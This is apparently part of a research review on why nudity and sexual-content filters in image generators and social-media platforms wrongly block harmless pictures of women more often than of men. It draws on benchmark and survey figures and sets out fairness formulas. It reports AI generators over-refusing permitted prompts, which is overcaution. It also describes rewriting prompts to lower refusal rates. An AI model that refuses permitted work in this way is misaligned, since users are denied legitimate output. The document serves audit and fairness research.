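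Across models and categories, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly. They describe this strong pattern as a fundamental trade-off, but their own table shows that a generator can do better on both counts. DALL-E 3's developer service refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX (18.5% against 29.1% and 35.9%) and responded safely to more of the harmful ones, either by refusing or by drawing something harmless (67.4% against 57.5% and 62.2%). Ranking only the five averages lowers the correlation to 0.7.

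The researchers also had Gemini rewrite the harmless prompts to sound safer. In the sexual category, refusals fell from 36.5% to 7.0% for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, from 68.0% to 50.5% for Imagen 3 and from 62.0% to 41.9% for FLUX. However, only 66.2% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

*OVERT* did not vary gender, and its sexual category mostly tests subject matter. Published examples include a school nurse giving students leaflets about safe sex and a teenager researching how adult films affect relationships. Filters may react to the word "sex" or to the combination of sex and minors, and an operator could defend a strict rule against that combination. A filter's results on these prompts may therefore not predict how well it handles pictures of adult dancers. The prompts are public, so an auditor could select those that mention an adult and swap the gender.

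### When a refusal may be right

DALL-E 3 has also refused most requests for pictures of people in one benchmark, for a reason that probably has nothing to do with nudity. Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *CuRe*, tested how well generators depict cultures from 64 countries. They requested 800 pictures from DALL-E 3 in each of six categories:

| Category | Pictures that DALL-E 3 returned |
|---|---|
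| Fashion | 97.6% |
| Food | 97.6% |
| Celebrations | 95.6% |
| Architecture | 94.8% |
| Art | 78.5% |
| People | 33.5% |

The two-thirds refusal rate in the last row applies to prompts that name 50 famous people, among them politicians, actors and athletes, not to pictures of people in general. A rule against depicting real public figures would explain the refusals, and under such a rule they would be correct blocks. Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose checker looks only for sexual content, returned 98.8% of the pictures requested in the same category.

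The other categories may be more relevant to bodies. Fashion includes 20 kinds of traditional clothing, and DALL-E 3 rarely refused anything in that category. Art had the second-lowest rate of images produced, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 blocked more pictures in art than in any other category, at 4.8%. Since art includes statues, frescoes and oil paintings, nudity may explain some of the refused or blocked images. Rege and colleagues don't give reasons for individual refusals. They did not vary gender or report separate rates for famous women and men.

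A lower refusal rate can also mean less protection. Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, studied the tendency to see Black girls as older and more sexual than white girls of the same age. In one test, they sent Meta's image generator sexualised requests that differed only in the girl's race. It should have refused them all, but it refused less often for Black girls than for white or Asian girls.

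This difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence for it is weak. The researchers sent as few as 15 requests per prompt to avoid losing access to the service. With 15 requests in each group, only a very large difference would be significant, such as 15 refusals for one group and 10 for the other. All the requests concerned girls, so the study did not test for gender differences. It does show why an audit of race needs both harmful and harmless requests.

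### What users and companies report

Users' complaints on OpenAI's forum are more relevant to the question of women and dancers than any of the five studies, but they can't be used to estimate failure rates, because people seldom post about requests that work. The complaints are mainly useful as a source of scenes for a matched test.

One forum user reported that OpenAI's filter blocked affection between men. If this happens regularly, a filter could be stricter with women in dance scenes and with men in romantic ones, and an average over all scenes could hide both effects. Comparing images of one woman with images of one man would not reveal the problem, so a test needs three versions of each scene, with two men, two women, and a man and a woman, in the same clothes and the same embrace.

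OpenAI could settle much of this with its own records, since it can see the blocked pictures and knows how many requests it receives. Its March 2025 system card for 4o image generation included measures of both unsafe output and over-refusal, or wrongful blocks. The card for Images 2.5 covers only prompts that testers designed to violate the company's policy, and it includes no measure of wrongful blocks for women or men.

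## What social-media moderation shows

Social-media platforms were using classifiers to find nudity and sexual content before today's image generators existed, and much more has therefore been written about those classifiers' mistakes. Most of this writing comes from journalists, campaigners and affected users, because outside researchers can't see the platforms' moderation logs. A platform can remove a post, suspend an account, or show a post to fewer people without telling its author, a practice users call shadowbanning.

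### The Guardian's tests of commercial classifiers

The best-known investigation is The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), by the journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann. They ran hundreds of photographs through classifiers that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell to other businesses. The photographs showed women and men in underwear, exercising, or having medical examinations that involved partial nudity. Microsoft's tool gave these scores:

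| Picture | Microsoft's score |
|---|---|
| Demonstration of a breast examination | 82% ("explicitly sexual in nature") |
| Pregnant belly | 90% ("sexually suggestive in nature") |
| Two women in underwear | 96% (racy) |
| Two men in underwear | 14% (racy) |
| Mauro bare-chested, in long trousers | Under 22% (racy) |
| Mauro wearing a bra | 97% (racy) |
| Mauro with a bra held next to him | 99% (racy) |

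The breast examination picture came from the US National Cancer Institute. Google's tool gave it the highest possible rating for raciness, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity". Google's tool also rated the pregnant belly "very likely" to be racy. The journalists concluded that the tools rate pictures of women, including women exercising, as racier than comparable pictures of men.

The percentages are the classifier's confidence in its label, so a score of 90% doesn't mean the tool would flag nine in ten pregnant bellies. What a platform would do with the picture also depends on the threshold the platform sets.

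Some of the labels may be correct. Amazon classes exposed female nipples as explicit, so "explicit nudity" could accurately describe a breast examination under its definitions. Microsoft's "explicitly sexual" is much harder to defend. The underwear pictures are also ambiguous. *Undress or fail* (Schacht, 2020) quotes Google's definition of "racy", which includes "skimpy or sheer clothing". Under a definition like that, people in underwear are racy whatever their sex, so Microsoft's tool labelled the women correctly but not the men. That is still unequal treatment, but flagging more men could fix it without helping any of the women.

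The bra test is the most informative because the person stayed the same. Mauro's score rose from under 22% to 97% when he put on a bra, even though it covered more of his chest, so the tool wasn't simply measuring bare skin. The score was also high with no woman in the picture. A classifier that reacts to bras will flag more pictures of women than of men because women wear most bras, even if the wearer's sex has no direct effect on the score.

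A journalistic test of this kind can show that a tool makes an error, and one picture of a pregnant belly with a score of 90% is enough to do that. The test can't show how often the tool makes the error, or how much more often for women, because the article doesn't give the number of pictures of each sex, the share that each tool flagged, or the number of pairs in which the man's picture scored higher. Leu and colleagues, who did count, found that the gap varied widely between classifiers.

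Microsoft disputed the conclusion. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said its "initial results" did not suggest that false positives were disproportionately common for women. The article includes no figures to support this, so readers can't check it against the journalists' examples. Microsoft and the journalists could both be right if the tool also makes many mistakes on pictures of men that the journalists didn't choose. In June 2021 anyone could test a picture on Microsoft's demonstration page, but by July that option was gone and testers needed an account and some code.

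Google replied that it keeps improving its classifiers. Amazon said that its tool only returns labels "for further evaluation by human moderators" and doesn't decide what is appropriate. That defence works only if the customer has people check the labels. An image generator that has to return a picture within seconds would probably act on the label alone.

### Hidden pictures and promoted pictures

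Mauro had started investigating after one of his LinkedIn posts, illustrated with two women in tube tops, got 29 views in an hour instead of his usual 1,000 or so. He posted the same text with a different picture and got 849 views. In a second test, a picture of two women in underwear got 8 views in an hour and a picture of two men got 655.

These differences are far too large to be explained by ordinary variation in how many people are online. But each picture was posted only once, and a feed can magnify a small early difference if it shows a post to more people after the first few react. LinkedIn told The Guardian that it combines automated techniques, expert reviewers and reports from members. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, but the article doesn't establish that LinkedIn used the classifier Microsoft sells. The view counts suggest that something reduced the women's reach, but they don't show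 what it was.

On Instagram, a larger test had found almost the reverse. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, and the European Data Journalism Network recruited 26 volunteers to follow some of 37 professional Instagram users, 14 of them men. A browser add-on opened each volunteer's feed at intervals and recorded the posts at the top. Kayser-Bril's *Undress or fail* reports that 21% of the 1,737 posts the professionals published contained women in bikinis or underwear or bare-chested men, but such posts made up 30% of those the volunteers saw. Posts with women in bikinis or underwear were 54% more likely to appear than expected from their numbers, and posts with bare-chested men were 28% more likely.

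Facebook, which owned Instagram, called the research "flawed in a number of ways". It said that Instagram ranks posts by the content and accounts a user has shown interest in, "not on arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear". It didn't answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions.

The objection has some merit. If volunteers lingered on swimwear, a feed that followed their interests would show them more of it even if it didn't promote bare skin in general. Schacht, who analysed an earlier cut of the same data, found that about a third of the volunteers with enough data didn't show the overall pattern, and that a few volunteers supplied a large share of the records. Kayser-Bril pointed to a 2015 Facebook patent that mentions using "state of undress" to predict engagement, but a patent doesn't show that a company uses the method.

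Schacht's test also overstated the strength of the evidence, because it treated about 2,900 sightings as independent when they involved only around 550 different posts. Whether a post contains a bikini doesn't change between sightings. If each post is counted once and the percentages stay the same, the result for women remains clear (20.8% of posts seen against 13.3% of posts published), but the result for men becomes borderline (9.5% against 7.0%).

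Women's pictures may not have received the bigger boost, either. When Schacht used Google's "racy" label instead of a list of garments, racy posts by women were 23% more likely to appear, and those by men were 38% more likely. Google's tool labeled 42.1% of the women's posts racy and 26.5% of the men's. If it mislabeled many ordinary pictures of women, including them would have made the boost for women's racy pictures look smaller than it was.

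A platform could promote a picture of a bikini on a beach because people respond to it, while demoting pictures its classifier judges slightly too suggestive. AlgorithmWatch's volunteers mostly followed people in food, travel, fitness, fashion and beauty, so the test provides little evidence about people whose pictures come close to being judged too suggestive.

### Pole dancers

Pole dancing is close to the line between acceptable and sexual content, because it began in strip clubs and dancers need bare skin to grip the pole. In *The Shadowban Cycle* (2021), Carolina Are, a researcher and pole dancer, used her own experience to study how Instagram reduced the visibility of "borderline" posts, which it allowed but preferred not to promote. Instagram had apologised to pole dancers in 2019 after wrongly demoting hashtags they used. The study describes how the practice affected a user, but one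 person's experience can't show how common it was.

Instagram has since published the rules for what it recommends to people who don't already follow an account. Under these rules, Instagram doesn't recommend pictures that could count as explicit or suggestive, and it gives see-through clothes as an example. Since 2023, Instagram has used a page called Account Status to tell users when a post has broken these rules and let them appeal.

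*‘Sexy jail’ and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) reports an open survey, held between May and July 2024, that asked 100 people who post pole dancing what they thought of that page. Asked whether being able to appeal had improved their experience, 72% said no, 22% maybe and 6% yes. These figures measure satisfaction, not the share of appeals that fail. Some appeals succeeded, but several dancers reported that Instagram later flagged the same videos again. Are had seen this on her own account, where posting one new video could bring back all the old violations. If these reports are accurate, people had corrected the classifier's mistakes but the system hadn't kept the corrections.

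The survey can't give a false positive rate. The researcher, Are, recruited respondents through her own Instagram following, with help from a pole-wear brand she represents, and dancers with a grievance had more reason to respond. Nobody counted how many videos the respondents had posted or judged whether the flagged ones were suggestive. The sample also can't show a gender gap, because 93% of the respondents were cisgender women.

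Several answers suggest that the pole matters as much as the dancer's sex. One respondent had videos flagged even though most of her skin was covered, and another had athletic routines in shorts flagged. Some had removed "pole" from their profiles, hoping to be seen. According to Are, bikini pictures by celebrities seem to stay visible. If the classifier has learned to associate poles with stripping, it would presumably flag men on poles too, though perhaps less often.

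The closest evidence to a comparison with men comes from Are, who told The Guardian that in 2019 Instagram wasn't showing her pictures under #FemaleFitness, a hashtag full of women "working out in a very tame way", while #MaleFitness, full of oiled men, worked normally. The pictures under the two hashtags weren't matched, and Instagram may have restricted the first because of a few explicit posts. An auditor of an image generator could separate the effect of gender from that of the apparatus with four prompts: a woman and a man on a dance pole, and the same two people on a gymnastics bar, all in identical clothes.

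### Plus-size users

The main case about body size is that of Nyome Nicholas-Williams, a Black plus-size model in Britain. According to Engadget, Instagram repeatedly deleted photographs of her with her arms over her bare chest in the summer of 2020. She argued that Instagram left up similar pictures of thin white women. According to Fashion Magazine, her photographer told the Observer that she had posted pictures of many white women wearing less, and that nobody had ever reported or deleted them.

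Facebook denied racial discrimination and said it banned pictures of people squeezing their breasts because of an association with pornography, as quoted in Dazed's *Instagram is finally changing its nudity policy*. A spokesperson later said that moderators hadn't applied this rule correctly. Instagram apologised and, in October 2020, changed the rule to allow people to hug, cup or hold their breasts. Jones (2020), in *Instagram changes nudity policy after campaign by black plus-size influencer*, attributed the change to the influencer's campaign.

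The case matters because the rule could affect body types differently. Arms folded across a large chest press into it, so a moderator or classifier checking for squeezing may detect it in a plus-size woman but not in a thin woman in the same pose. This could happen without anyone intending a difference by size or race. Rewriting the rule doesn't necessarily remove the problem, because somebody still has to decide where holding ends and squeezing begins. According to Are, leaked internal memos from later in 2020 revealed new distinctions of this kind.

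The case involves only one person's photographs, though, so it is limited evidence of a pattern. Nicholas-Williams is both Black and plus-size, so the case can't separate the effects of race and body size. It is also unclear whether a classifier, another user's report or a human moderator started each removal. NDTV noted that Instagram didn't respond directly to the charge of racial bias. Even a broader comparison by the photographer would have needed pictures with the same pose and the same amount of attention from other users, because a well-known model's pictures may attract more reports.

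Few surveys can fill the gap. Only 7% of the pole dancers in Are's sample identified as plus-size, or about seven people.

### Transgender and Black users

For race and gender identity, there is at least a survey that compared groups. For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed 909 adults in the United States, deliberately recruiting extra transgender people, people from ethnic minorities and conservatives. Overall, 29% said yes when asked whether a platform had taken down any of their content in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with".

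Among transgender respondents, 46% reported having content removed, compared with 26% of cisgender respondents. After adjustment for age, race, politics and other characteristics, the odds of a removal (the chance that it happened divided by the chance that it didn't) were 3.2 times as high for transgender respondents as for others, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 5.1. The odds were 1.4 times as high for Black respondents as for white ones, which was just short of statistical significance. However, Black respondents were significantly more likely to lose whole accounts (16% against 10%).

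In the survey, women's odds of losing content were 1.2 times men's, with an interval of 0.9 to 1.7, so there was no clear gap. This doesn't contradict the tests on pictures, because the survey covered every kind of post, including politics and Covid-19, and a gap confined to swimwear or dancing could easily go undetected in the overall figure.

The question also measures people rather than posts. If every post has the same chance q of removal, somebody who makes n posts has this chance of losing at least one:

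1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

People who post more are more likely to answer yes even when the platform treats every post alike. Transgender respondents would have had to post about twice as much for this alone to explain the gap between 26% and 46%. Haimson and colleagues didn't record how much people posted, so they couldn't rule this out.

A second survey, of 207 people who were transgender, Black or conservative and had lost content or an account, asked what the platforms had removed. The researchers compared the descriptions with the platforms' rules:

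| Group (some people belong to more than one) | Removed as adult, but within the rules | Adult content that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender (66 people) | 14 | 3 |
| Black (100 people) | 8 | 11 |
| Conservative (70 people) | 2 | 10 |

The details of removed posts are better evidence of wrongful blocks than the overall removal rate. Conservatives in the first survey also lost content more often than moderates, but the researchers judged that most of their removed adult posts had broken the rules. Transgender respondents mostly described mistakes. One lost a selfie with a taped chest, which the platform's rules allowed, and another reported losing videos of cats for "inappropriate sexual content". Mayworm, Albert and Haimson, in *Misgendered During Moderation*, later examined such removals through the Oversight Board's case on bare chests.

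But the researchers never saw the posts and relied on what respondents told them. Respondents believed that other users acting as moderators had made about 23% of the content removals, and they didn't know who had made another 14%. The study therefore can't isolate classifier errors.

Eleven of the 100 Black respondents had lost posts about racism or racial justice, a higher share than in the other groups. A nudity filter wouldn't make that mistake. According to a news report that Haimson and colleagues cite, Facebook's own researchers found in 2019 that a proposed automated system for Instagram would be 50% more likely to disable Black users' accounts than white users', and managers then halted the research. The researchers could see the company's decisions, but their finding concerned accounts, not pictures.

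DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021) analysed more than 20,000 images and websites and found that Google's software was more likely to rate search results racy for "Brazilian women" or "Thai women" than for "American women". DW described rows of young women in the results for some nationalities and politicians and athletes for others, so at least part of the difference came from the search results. The software may also have judged similar pictures differently.

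### Women's health

The most recent surveys concern posts about women's health. In 2025 the Center for Intimacy Justice, a US advocacy group, published a survey of 159 charities, businesses, educators and creators. According to Thomas (2025), 63% had lost content on Meta's platforms and 55% on TikTok. Health Tech World's *The femtech companies taking on Big Tech over digital censorship* reports that Meta had rejected advertisements from 84% of the businesses, and that 64% had lost product listings on Amazon.

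Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, asked the companies to respond. Amazon and Google pointed to their appeals processes, and Google said it had recently allowed more sexual health products in advertisements. TikTok said its rules applied to everyone, and Meta didn't reply.

The formula for removals per person applies here too, so a figure like 63% can result from a low removal rate. An organisation with 500 posts would have a 63% chance of losing at least one if the platform removed only 0.2% of them. With 50 posts, the rate would have to be 2%. The survey supports the claim that removals are a common experience for these organisations, but it doesn't show whether platforms remove their posts more often than other people's.

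The Center also reported that platforms accepted advertisements for men's sexual health products that used innuendo and explicit images. This suggests a double standard, but rejected advertisements aren't visible, so a fair comparison would also need the rejection rate for men's companies.

In another survey, by the British campaign CensHERship, 95% of the 95 respondents reported at least one problem. According to the Irish Examiner's *Women's voices are being silenced on social media*, 53% now censor themselves. Anyone with the link could fill in the survey form, *Have you experienced women's health and sexual wellbeing content being censored*, which encouraged people to share it. People who had never had a problem had little reason to respond, so the 95% figure mostly reflects who filled in the form. The self-censorship figure is more useful, because it suggests that counting removals misses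 the posts that people no longer make.

Many of these complaints also concern words rather than pictures. The founder of Béa Fertility, which sells an insemination kit, told Context that Amazon blocked "vagina" on her company's page but accepted "semen". This is a single case, but an auditor could easily test a generator's text check for the same disparity by requesting the same medical diagram with each word.

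Platforms may remove posts for reasons unrelated to sex or nudity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, collected examples of deleted posts about abortion and reported that almost none broke the platforms' stated rules. Meta most often cited its ban on trading in restricted goods such as medicines. These removals were probably wrongful, but they aren't evidence of how a classifier judges women's bodies. Critics can also report posts they dislike. The founder of The Sex Talk Arabic, which discusses gender-based violence, told Context that such reports had led to suspensions.

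### What carries over to image generators

The labels carry over most directly to image generation. Social-media platforms and image generators both use filters for nudity and sexual content, and "suggestive" is as vague for a generated picture as for a photograph. Some suppliers are also the same. Google and Microsoft offer both image generators and image classifiers, and anyone who builds a service on an open generator can buy a commercial classifier to check its output. If a service had used Microsoft's tool as the Guardian tested it and blocked every image that scored above 80% in any sexual category, it would have blocked the pictures of the breast examination, the pregnant belly and the women in underwear, but allowed those of the men.

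Those scores may not apply to current image generators, which need to be tested separately. A company that sells both a moderation tool and an image generator may use different classifiers in each, and Microsoft and Google have had years to update their moderation tools. Newer monitors might also allow the breast examination image, because the prompt would make clear what it shows.

An image generator's filter checks a picture before anyone else can see it and report it. User reports are a possible source of bias in almost all the social-media evidence on dancers, plus-size models and transgender users. If reports from hostile viewers caused most of the removals of these users' posts, image generators could have a much smaller gender gap in false positives.

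Account penalties can also make a small error rate look much larger. On Instagram, posting something that the platform won't recommend can make the whole account ineligible for recommendation. A dancer with one wrongly flagged video out of 50 might lose reach on all 50, although the classifier's error rate was only 2%. Platforms may also delete accounts. *An autoethnography of automated powerlessness* (Are, 2023) describes how this happened to its author. An image generator's filter normally assesses each request separately, so one wrongful block doesn't stop the next request.

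Finally, the people on social media are real, so platforms have to consider consent. As in the dispute over bare chests, that reason for blocking is much weaker when the person is imaginary.

Photo editing also involves real people, so it is the best place to repeat the Guardian's tests. With the subjects' permission, an auditor could upload matched photographs of women and men in underwear, at the gym and in medical examinations, and request the same lighting change for each. Unlike Instagram's users, the auditor would know exactly how many harmless pictures were uploaded.

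## Why filters err more often on women

When a safety classifier flags harmless pictures of women more often than those of men, there are four likely causes. The classifier may have learned from web data to associate women with sex. The people or programs that labelled its training pictures may have judged pictures of women more strictly. Pictures of women may break the rules more often, which affects the error rates of even a carefully built filter. And the operator may have chosen the threshold by looking only at the overall error rate.

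Several causes can act at once. Women were over-represented among the sexual pictures that OpenAI filtered out of DALL·E 3's training data, and the company suggested two reasons: public datasets contain more sexualised pictures of women, and the classifier may have learned a bias. OpenAI did not estimate how much each contributed, which would have required testing each separately.

### Women and sex in web data

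Many classifiers use CLIP, a model trained to match pictures from the web with their captions. If sexual captions mostly accompany pictures of women, CLIP learns to associate a woman's face or hair with sexual words. A filter that scores pictures by their similarity to those words may then score a fully dressed woman higher than a man in the same clothes.

OpenAI kept CLIP's training data private, so researchers have studied LAION-400M, an open substitute with about 414 million captioned pictures. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) searched it for ordinary words such as "Aunty" and "Abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother") and got pornography. The search tool could have caused these results, so they also counted captions directly. "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, appeared in 34,516 captions, and 34% of these had a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption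 or web address. The share was 28% for "Latina" and 16% for "Nun".

These shares may be too high. The list of sexual terms included "hot", so if the search matched parts of words, it would have counted every "photo" and "hotel". LAION's automatic tag rated 79% of the suspect "Desi" pictures as unlikely to be sexual. Birhane and colleagues took this as a sign that the tag was unreliable, but an overcount would produce the same result. They also didn't count words specific to men, so the figures don't measure how much more often sexual captions accompany women than men.

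*Large image datasets* (2020) reports that in ImageNet, an older collection sorted into 1,000 categories, the categories with the highest NSFW scores showed mostly young women. But those scores came from a classifier that may itself be biased against women. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) offers evidence that doesn't depend on a classifier. Stable Diffusion models cropped 54% of their pictures of nude men at the waist and sometimes gave men female genitals, but never gave women male genitals. The models had probably been trained on far more images of nude women than of nude men.

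Models learn pairings of this kind from their training data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender of 200 million people in the dataset. They took 2,261 words, mostly for social roles such as "sailor" or "homeowner", and calculated how often each word's pictures showed women. They then measured how much more strongly a CLIP model trained on the same data associated each word with women than with men. The gender balance of the words' pictures predicted 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's associations, depending on the test pictures. Few of the words were sexual, so the study shows how a bias could spread from data to models but doesn't measure the association between women and sexual content. Men also appeared with crime-related captions 57% more often than their share of the dataset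 would predict, so a filter for violence could err more often on men.

Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, tested the sexual association directly in nine CLIP models. They collected non-sexual photographs of 20 women and 20 men in each of three professions: scientists, doctors and chief executives. For each photograph, they calculated:

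association = average similarity to sexual phrases − average similarity to words for the profession

The sexual phrases included "person to kiss" and "person to undress". The effect size is the difference between the women's and men's average associations, divided by the standard deviation across all the photographs. By convention, 0.8 is large. The effect was significant for executives in eight models, for doctors in seven and for scientists in three. In the version of CLIP that Stable Diffusion uses, the effect size was 1.11 for doctors, 0.68 for executives and −0.07 for scientists.

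A filter, however, uses only the similarity to sexual phrases and subtracts nothing from it. Suppose that photographs of female and male doctors both have a similarity of 0.20 to the sexual phrases, but the women's photographs have a similarity of 0.22 to "doctor" and the men's 0.25. After subtraction, the women's association is higher (−0.02 against −0.05), yet a filter would treat the two groups alike. The effect may therefore come partly from a stereotype about who is a doctor, and that stereotype wouldn't cause wrongful blocks.

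Wolfe and colleagues also used photographs of ten white women, each wearing either a black shirt or a black bra. In seven of the nine models, words for anger matched the shirt photographs better than the bra photographs. The researchers interpret this as a sign that CLIP represents partly clothed women less as people. No comparable set of photographs of men exists, so the result may apply to anyone in underwear.

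An auditor can test this cause by taking pairs of pictures that differ only in the apparent sex of the face and recording each picture's similarity to each of the filter's phrases. If the similarity to "nude" rises when a woman's face replaces a man's above the same buttoned coat, CLIP is using the person's apparent sex as a cue. The heat maps that centred on women's faces are only weak evidence of this. To trace the cue to the training data, researchers would have to train two copies of CLIP, one of them on data in which sexual captions accompany women and men equally often, and build the same filter on each.

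### Labels that pass from one product to another

A classifier also picks up the habits of whoever labelled its training pictures. Increasingly, those labels come from another program.

OpenAI says it built the classifier that blocked racy pictures from DALL·E 3 by adding a small scoring model to a CLIP image encoder, whose associations it left unchanged. To label the training pictures, it first ran users' prompts through a text classifier and counted any picture made from a prompt flagged as unsafe as racy. Many of these labels were wrong, because an unsafe prompt can still produce a harmless picture.

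OpenAI then cleaned the labels with a Microsoft image-analysis service, which scores how likely a picture is to be racy. The company didn't trust Microsoft's own yes-or-no verdict. Instead, it ranked the pictures by score, had people check a sample of 1,024, chose a threshold from the results and relabelled the whole dataset. The rates on one of its test sets were:

| Stage of development | Racy pictures detected | Harmless pictures flagged |
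|---|---|---|
| Labels taken from prompts | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 87.6% | 16.9% |
| Labels cleaned with Microsoft's service | 87.4% | 9.6% |
| Final version | 88.1% | 10.4% |

False positives fell by more than half with almost no loss of detection. Better training settings cut the rate by 5.4 percentage points, and cleaning the labels then cut it by another 7.3. The final rate of 10.4% was measured on a test set, which need not resemble ordinary requests, so it doesn't measure how often users experienced false positives.

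OpenAI didn't publish these rates by gender, so any effect on women has to be inferred. The first set of labels could easily have been skewed, because if people write sexual prompts mostly about women, harmless pictures of women will often be labeled "racy". Cleaning would have corrected many of these labels, but it could also have introduced the bias that the Guardian reported in Microsoft's tool, which rated women in underwear as far racier than men. Human checks on 1,024 pictures wouldn't necessarily have removed that bias, because OpenAI used them to set one threshold for everyone. The Guardian may have tested a different version of the tool from the one OpenAI used.

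A classifier trained on another classifier's labels doesn't always inherit its gender bias. According to Riccio and colleagues, NudeNet's developers first trained it on 160,000 pictures labelled by Yahoo's classifier, and then on their own data. When Riccio and colleagues tested both classifiers on nudes in art, Yahoo's flagged women and men almost equally, but NudeNet flagged women more often. NudeNet's gap on those pictures therefore probably came from something other than Yahoo's labels. Newer tools are still trained on machine-made labels, such as the Freepik classifier, which learned from 100,000 "synthetically labeled" pictures, according to *Bias at the End of the Score*.

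To check whether a classifier inherited errors from the tool that labelled its training pictures, an auditor can run both on the same harmless pictures. Suppose the tool flags 40 of 1,000 pictures of women and the classifier flags 30. If their errors were unrelated, both would flag only one or two of the same pictures. An overlap of 20 would suggest that the classifier inherited errors, unless those pictures were difficult to classify. To test for that, the auditor should also run a classifier trained on unrelated labels. The developer can also have people relabel the training pictures without seeing the old labels, then retrain the classifier. If the gender gap shrinks, the old labels caused at least part of it.

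### When rule-breaking is more common in one group

A gap can also appear when a filter is equally reliable for both sexes, in one sense of "reliable". Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relationship, which in the terms used here is:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate, and TPR is the true positive rate, or detection rate. The base rate, p, is the share of pictures that break the rule, so p / (1 − p) is the number of rule-breaking pictures per harmless one. PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of blocks that are correct, so (1 − PPV) / PPV is the number of wrongful blocks per correct one.

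Suppose that 2% of a generator's pictures of women and 0.5% of its pictures of men break the rule. For both sexes, the filter has a precision of 80% and detects 90% of rule-breaking pictures. In 200,000 pictures of each sex, the results would be:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking pictures | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Rule-breaking pictures blocked | 3,600 | 900 |
| Harmless pictures | 196,000 | 199,000 |
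| Harmless pictures blocked | 900 | 225 |
| False positive rate | 0.46% | 0.11% |

One block in five is wrong for each sex, but a harmless picture of a woman is four times as likely to be blocked. The formula doesn't make this gap inevitable. If the filter blocked 0.2% of harmless pictures of each sex and detected 90% of the rule-breaking ones, its precision would be 90% for women and 69% for men. When base rates differ between the sexes, an imperfect filter must also differ in at least one of precision, detection rate and the share of harmless pictures it blocks.

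A classifier trained to predict rule-breaking as accurately as possible tends to produce more false positives for women, because the person's sex helps predict whether an unclear picture breaks the rule. For example, if 4,000 of 200,000 pictures of women break the rule, and 1,000 of 200,000 pictures of men do, a blurred picture might have features that are 50 times as common in rule-breaking pictures as in harmless ones. The odds that it breaks the rule are then 50 × 4,000 / 196,000, or just over 1 to 1, if it shows a woman, and 50 × 1,000 / 199,000, or about 1 to 4, if it shows a man. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier would block the picture of the woman and pass the picture of the man.

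By the same reasoning, base rates can't explain flags on ordinary faces. A clear portrait of a woman in a coat contains no evidence of nudity, so its chance of breaking the rule is at most the 2% for images of women in general, and a classifier that flags it has learned a false association.

Different base rates also don't plausibly explain why the LAION classifier flagged harmless web photographs of women 28 times as often as those of men. If its precision and detection rate were the same for both sexes, and 0.5% of the pictures of men broke the rule, about 12% of the pictures of women would have to break it, which is implausibly high for a collection already filtered for pornography.

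The difference in base rates between women and men depends on the generator and the prompt. Wolfe and colleagues had two people rate pictures that VQGAN-CLIP, an early generator, made from the prompts "an 18 year old girl" and "an 18 year old boy". The raters called 75% and 88% of the female pictures sexualised, against 9% and 12% of the male ones. But in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), people gave pictures of women made from neutral prompts lower NSFW ratings than pictures of men made from positive or negative prompts. Nationality also matters. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion's pictures had an average "sexy" score of 0.11 for women from Britain and 0.63 for Latin American women. Stable Diffusion's safety checker blocked 17 of 150 pictures of women from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru.

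A measured base rate can also contain the bias it is supposed to explain. If raters are stricter with women, or the rule bans bare chests only for women, more pictures of women will count as rule-breaking. Chouldechova raises a similar problem with crime data, which record who was arrested rather than who committed a crime.

### Is such a gap unfair?

The formula comes from a dispute about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had wrongly labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white ones as higher risk. Its maker replied that the high-risk label was equally precise for both groups. Both were right about the numbers, which was possible because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones were rearrested.

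Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He gives the example of a caving trip that is too dangerous for people over six feet tall, where the organisers can't measure height and so exclude everyone with a long stride. If stride predicts height equally well for both sexes, the rule will wrongly exclude a larger share of men under six feet than of women under six feet, because men are taller on average. The organisers could equalise the rates only by using a different cut-off for each sex, which would treat a man and a woman differently even when they were equally likely to be too tall. For an image filter, equalising the rates would mean blocking a man's picture and passing a woman's that was just as likely to break the rule.

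*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, however, argues that precision concerns what to believe about someone, while fairness usually concerns how to treat them. It recommends comparing each group's ratio of false positives to false negatives and treating a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not proof of it. The invented filter passes this test if we calculate the ratio from the number of pictures, since both groups have 2.25 wrongful blocks for each miss, but fails if we use error rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) objects that false positive rates can mislead unless we know how risk is distributed in each group. For example, more of the harmless pictures of women might show swimwear and so lie closer to the threshold.

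The right measure also depends on what follows a flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal miss rates may matter most when a flag only leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates when it leads to detention. An image filter usually blocks a picture without a second look, so each error harms the user, though far less than detention would.

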